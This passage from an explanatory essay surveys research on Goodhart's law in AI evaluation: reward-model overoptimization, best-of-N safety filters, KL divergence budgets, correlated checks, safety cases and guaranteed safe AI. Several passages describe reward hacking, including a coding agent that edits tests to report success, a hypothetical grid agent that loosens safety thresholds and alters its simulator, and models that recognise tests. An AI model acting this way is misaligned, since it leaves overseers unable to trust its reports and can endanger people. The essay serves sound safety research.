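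The correction works because large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve. An error of at least six standard deviations in the agent's favour occurs about once in a billion versions. In a distribution with *heavy tails*, extreme values are much more common. For example, the chance of an error larger than $x$ might shrink like $1/x^3$, so that an error ten times larger is only 1,000 times rarer. This is a *power law*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens under several combinations when people keep an ever smaller share of top scorers:

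| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting more narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising, and its correlation with the measure fades very slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal stops improving, and the correlation drops to zero |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average without any selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure remains excellent |
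| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Further selection lowers the goal |

In the third row, a higher score is a sign of lower quality among the versions the company keeps. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1, the error follows the $1/x^3$ law, and the company keeps only versions that score at least 10. A version with quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and a version with quality 1 needs at least 9. Under this law, errors above a given size average one and a half times that size. The worst versions that pass therefore score 15 on average, and the best score 14.5.

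From such cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. If the measure and the goal have correlation $\rho$, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of top scorers than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}.$$

They contrast this with errors on a bell curve, for which the measure stays informative down to a share of roughly $e^{-1/(2\alpha^2)}$:

| Correlation | Narrowest selection by the rule of thumb | Rough limit for bell-curve errors |
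|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 49% | Top 12% |
| 0.99 | Top 14% | Top one in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | Top 1% | No practical limit |

(The formula gives 48.4% in the first row, which the paper states as 49%.) A correlation of 0.9 would please most test designers, but the rule would let them discard only the lower half of the candidates. However, the gap between the columns shows that correlation alone cannot set a limit. The rule can be too strict even for heavy-tailed errors. In one example where both goal and error follow power laws, the rule would forbid selecting more narrowly than about one in 256, but selection became harmful only at around one in 4 million.

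El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure differed from the goal only in underestimating this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score reached 986 on the goal, while the best version reached 56,539. The simulation illustrates how a small mistake about feedback can produce a large error where the measure is highest, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as evidence that real recommender systems fail in the same way.

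### A filter that fails under search

Selection can also defeat a safety threshold whose error rate stays the same. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model generates $N$ candidate answers and a scoring model picks one. In its toy problem, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the safety threshold, 1% are unsafe but also pass, and the other 60% are unsafe and fail. The scoring model then picks the passing candidate it rates highest, and its overestimates are much more extreme for unsafe candidates than for safe ones.

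Increasing the number of candidates from one to 8,192 raised the share of approved answers that were unsafe from 2.3% to 99.96% and lowered the average true reward from 0.79 to 0.20. The filter still wrongly approved the same 1% of candidates, but the search had become good at finding them. A regulator who certified the filter from random samples would have measured its error rate correctly but learned very little about the answers users would receive. A filter that approved no unsafe candidates would have prevented this effect.

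### Errors that depend on the goal

The results in the first table assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false for AI systems. For example, an agent that skips its work and edits the test to report success has both low quality and a large error in its favour.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in two cases. They call the effect *benign* if the correlation between measure and goal fades but the goal still reaches its maximum, *weak* if the goal stalls below its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum.

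In the first case, goal and error jointly follow bell curves and may be correlated. Selecting for a high score is then never harmful as long as the goal varies more than the error, though correlation changes how much quality each extra point of score adds. In the coding-agent example, each point adds 0.8 points of quality if the error is independent, 0.73 if the covariance between quality and error is 0.2, and 0.94 if it is −0.2.

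In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Suppose the average goal is 1 and the smallest possible error is also 1. If the error's tail shrinks like $1/x^2$, options that score above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. If it shrinks like $1/x^3$, their average goal is about 0.000001. The thinner of these two heavy tails therefore lowers the average goal more, though the independent cases would suggest the opposite. An evaluator who knew the exact distribution of a measure's errors would still need to know which options had the large errors.

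### How far training moves a model

Developers can try to stay in the region where a measure works by limiting how far they move a model from its starting point. The usual yardstick is *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the starting model produces output $x$ with probability $Q(x)$ and the trained model with probability $P(x)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

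The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If a model chose the more cautious of two answers half the time before training and 90% of the time afterward, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. For best-of-N, it is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Like the drift index of Sahoo and colleagues, the divergence measures distance from a starting point, but it compares probabilities rather than the features of individual answers.

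Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much of this optimization was possible before the reward model's scores became unreliable. Collecting enough human judgements for this would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its "gold" judgements.

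As the language model moved further from its starting point, its score on the proxy kept rising, while its gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold reward followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could take more optimization before the reward fell.

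If all the errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, the gold reward would never have fallen. The usual explanation for the fall, given in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, an evaluator may learn to favor length and then reward answers that are far too long.

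The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on preference data and had GPT-4 judge the results. Models with looser limits on divergence from the starting model peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

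### Comparisons and divergence

A developer would like to know where the peak is before training passes it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the achievable gain to the amount of data used to train the proxy. Let $M$ now stand for the number of comparisons in that data, and $K$ for the *divergence budget*, the largest KL divergence the developer allows. They prove that the gain in true reward over the starting model is at most

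$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of $K$ or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller.

The limit from $K$ follows because a divergence of $K$ is about as good as picking the best of $e^K$ random answers, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average. The limit from the data follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The developer has learned nothing about any other answer, so no method can do better on average than the best of those.

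More data raises the limit on gains very slowly. If $p$ is 1%, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations, and 500 times as many (300,000) allow at most 4.2. This implies that the budget $K$ should grow like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one increases the risk of exploiting the proxy's errors. In best-of-N terms, a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double $N$.

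To test how the gain depends on the amount of training data, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 80.3% for a $\sqrt{M}$ curve and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A $\log M$ curve explained 99.0%, which is too close to the predicted curve to clearly separate the two. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies, the predicted curve fitted best throughout.

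This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for a particular budget. Aouad and colleagues found the best $N$ for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, which a real developer doesn't have. They varied $M$ and measured the height of the peak, but did not check whether a budget set in advance by the rule would have reached that peak.

The theory doesn't locate the peak precisely either. Besides the upper limit on the gain, the paper proves a lower limit that some proxy can reach, which stops growing when $K$ reaches $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$. With $M$ = 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1%, the lower limit stops growing at $K = 2.0$ (best-of-20), while the upper limit keeps growing until $K = 8.7$ (best-of-16,000). Nobody has a value of $p$ for a real model, because $p$ is a simplified stand-in for how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

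The theorem also doesn't predict the fall in true reward that makes the budget necessary. It assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and its ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy too far would waste effort but do no harm. In experiments, the true reward falls because real proxies have worse errors, and the formula doesn't account for how bad those errors are.

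### The information in a safe objective

If people could give an AI system a good enough objective, they would not need to limit optimization. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information such an objective must contain. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. The designer has a true reward function $r^*$ that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but can provide only an approximation $\hat r$, which is fixed in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and does whatever maximizes $\hat r$.

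Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing incompetent behaviour with misdirected behaviour. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over, which is useless but harmless. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best average value that such uninformed behaviour can achieve. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world into a state nobody wants. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best average value that results from competently pursuing an objective unrelated to the true one, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that result. They assume that $\bar V$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$, and they call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

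To stay above the threshold, the objective must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}\bigl(\bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The left side is the *mutual information* between the true reward and the approximation. The designer has to communicate at least this many bits. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, so the second factor on the right is the divergence between two such coins. It grows as arbitrary objectives become more dangerous. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits.

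A low *attainability* $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ makes the requirement large. $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the chance that an agent that knows its environment can bring about the easiest outcome when it aims for exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If this chance is one in a million, the designer has to provide about 4 million bits. Specifying one safe outcome is not enough, because that outcome will probably turn out to be impossible. The objective has to rank a safe outcome highest among whatever outcomes prove possible.

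Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that makes this reasoning easy to follow. Each possible outcome is randomly safe or unsafe, and randomly attainable or not. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. We can picture this by giving each outcome one of 1,000 labels and making only the outcomes with one particular label attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that $\hat r$ ranks highest. The designer doesn't know in advance which label will be attainable, so $\hat r$ must rank a safe outcome highest within nearly every label. To be safe 90% of the time, the designer needs at least 5.5 bits per label, or about 5,500 bits in total.

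Random behaviour can be much safer than this agent. In the example, say, 95% of policies could be safe even though only 1% of outcomes are, so an agent that picked a policy at random would be safe 95% of the time without any information from the designer. But Marklund and colleagues assume this gap. The assumption is plausible for the fallen robot, because causing large-scale harm usually takes some skill, but less plausible for an agent that already has access to dangerous equipment.

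### Software for an energy grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. If it acts at random, it probably won't produce a change that the engineers accept. But suppose a highly capable agent is given an objective based on few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. It scores well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has grown.

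The engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually fix any particular failure, but argue there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They estimate that describing a single outcome for the grid software might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The formula gives such a total only under extreme assumptions. With an attainability of one in a billion and the earlier figure of 4 bits, the requirement is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The total reaches terabytes per outcome only if acceptable outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes nearly as much information as writing it out. This may be true among all conceivable sequences of sensor readings and log entries, because most of them would be noise.

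Even half a gigabyte is far more than preference data provides. Each comparison yields at most one bit, so the largest data set of Aouad and colleagues contains at most 300,000 bits. But language models also learn about human preferences from their training text, which is much larger. Nobody knows how much of that information ends up in a model's final objective.

### Outcomes that resemble each other

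The theorem's weakest point is its assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one gives no information about any other. Someone who knows that a blackout on Monday is bad also knows that a blackout on Tuesday is bad, and machine learning relies on this kind of generalisation.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption. They divide outcomes into groups so that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, while rewards are independent between groups. The same formula then holds, with $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ as the chance of reaching any outcome in the easiest group. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

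That argument assumes an extreme case. Suppose instead that each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. A capable agent could reach a given group 63% of the time, and the requirement in the simple case would fall from about 5,500 bits to 9. Nine bits might still not be enough, since the formula gives only a minimum, but the theorem would no longer be an obstacle. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how outcomes group together in the real world, which nobody has measured.

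The theorem also applies only to an objective that stays fixed while the agent learns. A designer who watches the agent and corrects the objective could forbid loosened thresholds when they first appear, without having foreseen them. Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a remedy, along with agents that ask when they are uncertain. Correcting the objective would not help if the first mistake were irreversible. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the theorem covers models that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, since such models don't explicitly maximise anything once people use them.

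### A little optimization

Weak optimization of a flawed objective can be better than none, even when strong optimization of the same objective is catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They let the agent choose a mixture of policies $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $P_0$ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent behaves like $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the unrestricted agent of the earlier theorem. They prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, some objective and some positive $\lambda$ give a better result than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the policies in $P_0$ may turn out to be better than others.

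The first small step depends only on behaviour the starting mixture already shows. If policies with a higher proxy reward tend to be better in that mixture, shifting a little weight towards them raises the average true reward. The damage comes from larger steps, which give most of the weight to a few unusual policies.

A short calculation gives a limit that people could measure. Suppose the proxy and true values of every policy lie between −1 and 1, and let $c$ be their covariance under the starting mixture. The true average then rises by at least

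$$c\lambda - \lambda^2,$$

because it initially grows at rate $c$ and the curve can bend down only so fast. If $c$ is 0.1, every $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.1 gives an improvement on average. People could estimate $c$ by grading a sample of the starting model's behaviour. But the guaranteed gain is tiny, at most 0.0025 in this example, and it concerns only the average, which can hide a rare disaster.

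### Could a divergence budget be the certificate?

A divergence budget is useful as a single quantity because developers can estimate the divergence during training, and the budget limits every kind of behaviour at once, including kinds that nobody thought to test. But KL divergence is very insensitive to rare events. Suppose the original coding agent deletes a customer database in one task in a billion, and the trained agent does so in one task in 1,000. Deletions have become a million times more common, but if nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.013, far less than the 0.19 for best-of-2 sampling.

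*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a model's proxy reward has a heavy tail, there is another policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model, though its true value may be no better. Such a policy behaves normally on nearly all tasks but very rarely produces an output with an extremely high score. For example, an output that scores 10,000 and occurs once in 1,000 tasks adds 10 to the average.

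The same paper has a more encouraging result for thin-tailed error. If the error is also independent of true value, a developer who penalises divergence can get as much true value as desired by loosening the penalty, provided the possible value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with thin tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Producing the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of cases would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about that reward model, but the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, and later models may have heavier tails.

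A strict enough KL budget can still guarantee that harm stays rare. But to guarantee that an agent that starts at one deletion per billion tasks stays below one per million, the budget would have to be about 0.000006, which almost any useful training would exceed.

Capping how much more common any output can become works much better. With best-of-$N$, a harmful answer can be selected only if at least one of the $N$ candidates is harmful, so the rate of harm is at most $N$ times the original rate. If the original agent deletes a database in one task in a billion, best-of-1,000 does so in at most one task in a million. This is a true certificate, because it holds however inaccurate or clever the scoring model is. But it only extends a safety claim from the original system to the new one, so someone must first establish the original rate. By the rule of three, that takes 3 billion tests without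 a failure.

Other measures of divergence lie between these two. The $\chi^2$ divergence, which Liu, Sun and Zheng used in their bound for correlated proxies, is about 1,000 for the agent whose KL divergence was 0.013, so a limit on it would catch the change. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) uses a related bound for robots that search for plans with a high learned reward. It derives a limit on the search, which the planner can check using the weights it gives its candidate plans. A limit on a measure that developers choose for its mathematical properties is therefore more promising than one on KL, which they use largely because it is convenient for training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a KL penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction.

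Instead of using a fixed budget, developers could stop training when the true reward starts to fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent window of training, and treating a drop towards zero as a warning. This requires measuring the true reward, though, and developers who could do that easily would train on it directly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that quality may deteriorate while the proxy is still improving, so a stopping rule needs separate evidence of quality that the training process cannot influence. A small set of careful human judgements could provide this evidence, as long as developers don't use it so often that it becomes another target.

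In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt that anyone can find in advance the breaking point past which optimizing a measure does harm. They argue that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so the rare, extreme errors in any measure of it are unknowable too, and that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They therefore call for a limit on optimization, such as stopping training early. "Unknowable" goes too far, because people can grade a model's outputs without having a formula for what they want. But 10,000 graded outputs reveal almost nothing about errors that occur once in 10 million, and strong optimization selects for such errors. The argument also weakens the proposed remedy, because developers who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell whether a given limit lies below it.

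When developers train a model in several rounds, any such budget has to cover the total change since the last model shown to be safe. If each round is allowed to up to double the rate of any behaviour, 20 rounds could multiply that rate by about a million.

Finally, a more capable model may do more damage with the same budget. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, which suggests that a budget might carry over to a larger model. But neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

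## Do several measures together certify more than one?

A limit on divergence extends a safety claim from one model to the next, but showing that the first model was safe requires a separate test. Many of the measures discussed so far have gaps that another measure might fill, so a regulator could require a system to pass several.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of unsafe systems. If their misses are independent, an unsafe system passes all three with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each check's misses share one cause, so that 5% of unsafe systems pass all three together. The joint miss rate is then about 5%, which is fifty times worse. In general, if each check misses a share $m$ of unsafe systems and a share $c$ gets past every check for the same reason, $k$ checks jointly miss

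$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^k.$$

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half of each check's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

With a shared cause, the second check nearly halves the miss rate, and the next eight achieve almost nothing.

### Causes that AI checks share

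Tests that use the same tasks all miss a harm that those tasks never provoke. A model that recognises tests can pass every behavioural test. Two thresholds calibrated on the same mistaken labels would also be wrong in the same way. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that experts found annotation errors in 52.8% of one benchmark for database queries, and that correcting the labels changed the ranking of the agents.

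Measures can also fail together because one language model grades the results of every test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if several different models screen for malicious inputs and fail independently, their combined failure rate might be the product of their individual rates. Later evidence makes independence doubtful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

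Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy using a similarity measure that adjusts for it. More accurate judges make fewer mistakes, but a second judge is therefore less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

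The 60% figure describes which wrong answer models choose, not how often they both miss an unsafe system, so it can't be used as $c$ in the formula. It matters more directly for grading, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

An evaluator could measure joint misses by running all the checks on systems known to be unsafe and counting how many pass every check. By the rule of three, supporting a joint miss rate of at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 unsafe systems, with none passing every check. Butler and Finelli found the same sample-size problem with redundant flight software. Researchers also create many of their unsafe test models deliberately, and deliberate faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

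*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a method that counts the contradictions models have in common, which requires no correct answers. If two models both accept a statement and its negation, they share at least one error. The count gives a minimum for the shared error, but a certificate needs a maximum. The method misses errors that models make in the same consistent way, because these produce no contradictions.

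It is therefore better to choose checks that would fail for different reasons. An inspection of the coding agent's permissions doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so an agent that recognises tests can't pass it by behaving well. Adding that inspection to a behavioural test probably gives more protection than adding a second behavioural test.

### Safety cases

A permissions inspection and a test score have no common unit, so someone has to explain what each contributes. Safety engineers do this with a safety case. They start with a top claim, keep dividing it into sub-claims until evidence can directly support each one, and state the assumptions. For the coding agent, the top claim might be that it will not permanently destroy customer data. One sub-claim could be that the agent has no permission to delete backups, and another that staff can restore the database from a backup. An inspection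 would support the first, and a restoration drill would support the second. Both would assume that nobody later gives the agent wider access.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted them to advanced AI and distinguished four types of argument:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
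- Control: it could cause one if unrestricted, but measures such as monitoring prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. This has already begun for cyberattacks, where the case for OpenAI's Astra models depends on safeguards instead of inability. They also ask developers to assess each part of a system alone, then how the parts could interact. The second step could catch two individually harmless agents leaking data through a shared folder. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

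Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates for them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work leaves out much of the engineering method it is named after. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft, for example, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy, and their argument is that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it.

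Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

The criticism about development is the most useful one for combining measures. A record of which dangerous data a company removed before training can be wrong, but the finished model can't make it wrong by recognising a test, so the record can add more than another test of that model. The comparison with aircraft has limits because engineers understand how a wing's design affects its strength far better than anyone understands how training data affects a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues' example shows where evidence from each stage would go, but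 gives only "X%" in place of results. They also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

### A confidence figure for the whole case

After reading a long safety case, a regulator may still want to know how likely its top claim is to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this probability for a small part of the UK institute's cyber template. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It depended on three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within another day.

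Barrett and colleagues gave the sub-claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, based on their evidence. Four supporting claims, which connect the evidence and sub-claims to the conclusion, got 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. If all seven are necessary, the probability $P$ that they are all true satisfies

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1-p_i)\Bigr) \;\leq\; P \;\leq\; \min_i p_i.$$

The doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 0.6. Multiplying the seven probabilities, which is correct if the claims are independent, gives 0.17. The same judgements about the evidence are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 0.6, depending on how the claims are related. (Barrett and colleagues write that the lower limit also assumes independence, but it holds without that assumption.)

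If one competent team runs both the monitoring and the shutdown, the sub-claims about them tend to be true together, which raises the chance that all of them are true. A shared cause has the opposite effect on backup checks, where any one check would be enough to catch a fault, because it raises the chance that they all fail. Anyone who calculates a confidence figure has to know whether each part of the argument depends on all of its claims being true or only one.

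High confidence in the whole also requires even higher confidence in each part. To reach 95% for this fragment, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) counted an average of 110 pieces of evidence in six published cases from various fields. If all 110 were necessary and independent, each would need a probability of about 99.95% to reach the same 95%.

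The calculation can even penalise careful work. Suppose a case has a confidence of 95%, and its authors notice an unstated assumption that they consider 98% likely to be true. Adding it lowers the figure to about 93%, although the system is no more dangerous. A developer with a target of 95% would have a reason to leave the assumption out. Authors can adjust the result by hand to reward thoroughness, but then it depends on their judgement and is harder to reproduce.

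Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a method that treats independent and dependent claims differently. They recommend the resulting confidence figure only as an additional tool, for example to find weak points in an argument or to weigh the cost of more evidence against the confidence it would add. Their main test is whether the argument survives determined attempts to refute it. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a single unresolved objection leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top claim, so strong evidence elsewhere can't compensate as it could in an average.

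There is little evidence that confidence figures are accurate. A NASA review, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that proponents usually presented an example with a plausible result rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with historical outcomes. The time required may be a smaller obstacle. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying one of three methods to a case with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours. But they assume that judging each piece of evidence takes an average of five minutes, which seems far too short for deciding whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities.

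Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the starting probabilities from a panel of language models acting as experts. This makes the estimates easier to repeat, but models with correlated errors could repeatedly agree on the wrong probability.

A confidence figure brings back the single number, and doubt about the argument can then outweigh its conclusion. Suppose a regulator has 95% confidence in a case that puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in a million or less. If the regulator knows nothing about the risk when the case is wrong, the overall bound is about 5%. Lowering the case's figure to one in a billion would hardly change that bound.

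### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace most of this judgement with mathematics. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The barrier function for a car in a crosswind is a small example. The equation for the car's position is the world model, staying away from the kerb is the specification, and the proof that no permitted gust pushes the car out of its safe set serves as the verifier.

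Some researchers argue that testing alone can't support high confidence in powerful systems. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s, for example, collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The result is one number, such as a failure probability of at most one in a billion, but its usefulness depends on all three parts. If the specification leaves out subtle flaws in code, the same number covers less harm. If the world model leaves out a way for the system to affect the world, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part separately. World models range from none at all, through unexplained simulators learned from data, to models derived from the laws of physics. Strong guarantees need a verifier in the top three of eleven levels, but even a perfect proof about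 an unexplained simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

They also show how to account for errors in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If coding agents make 10,000 changes a day and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each change, the guarantee is 99% for one day but only 37% for 100 days. A better proof would not help, because the formula already assumes a perfect one.

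In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can then examine the assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false.

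Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system could be dangerous with an accurate model of a single route to harm, while a proof of safety has to cover every route.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, as the car proof does for every gust up to half a metre. For a coding agent, a set broad enough to be realistic might leave few useful actions that anyone could prove safe.

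The largest effort these sources describe to build the necessary tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the skills anyway.

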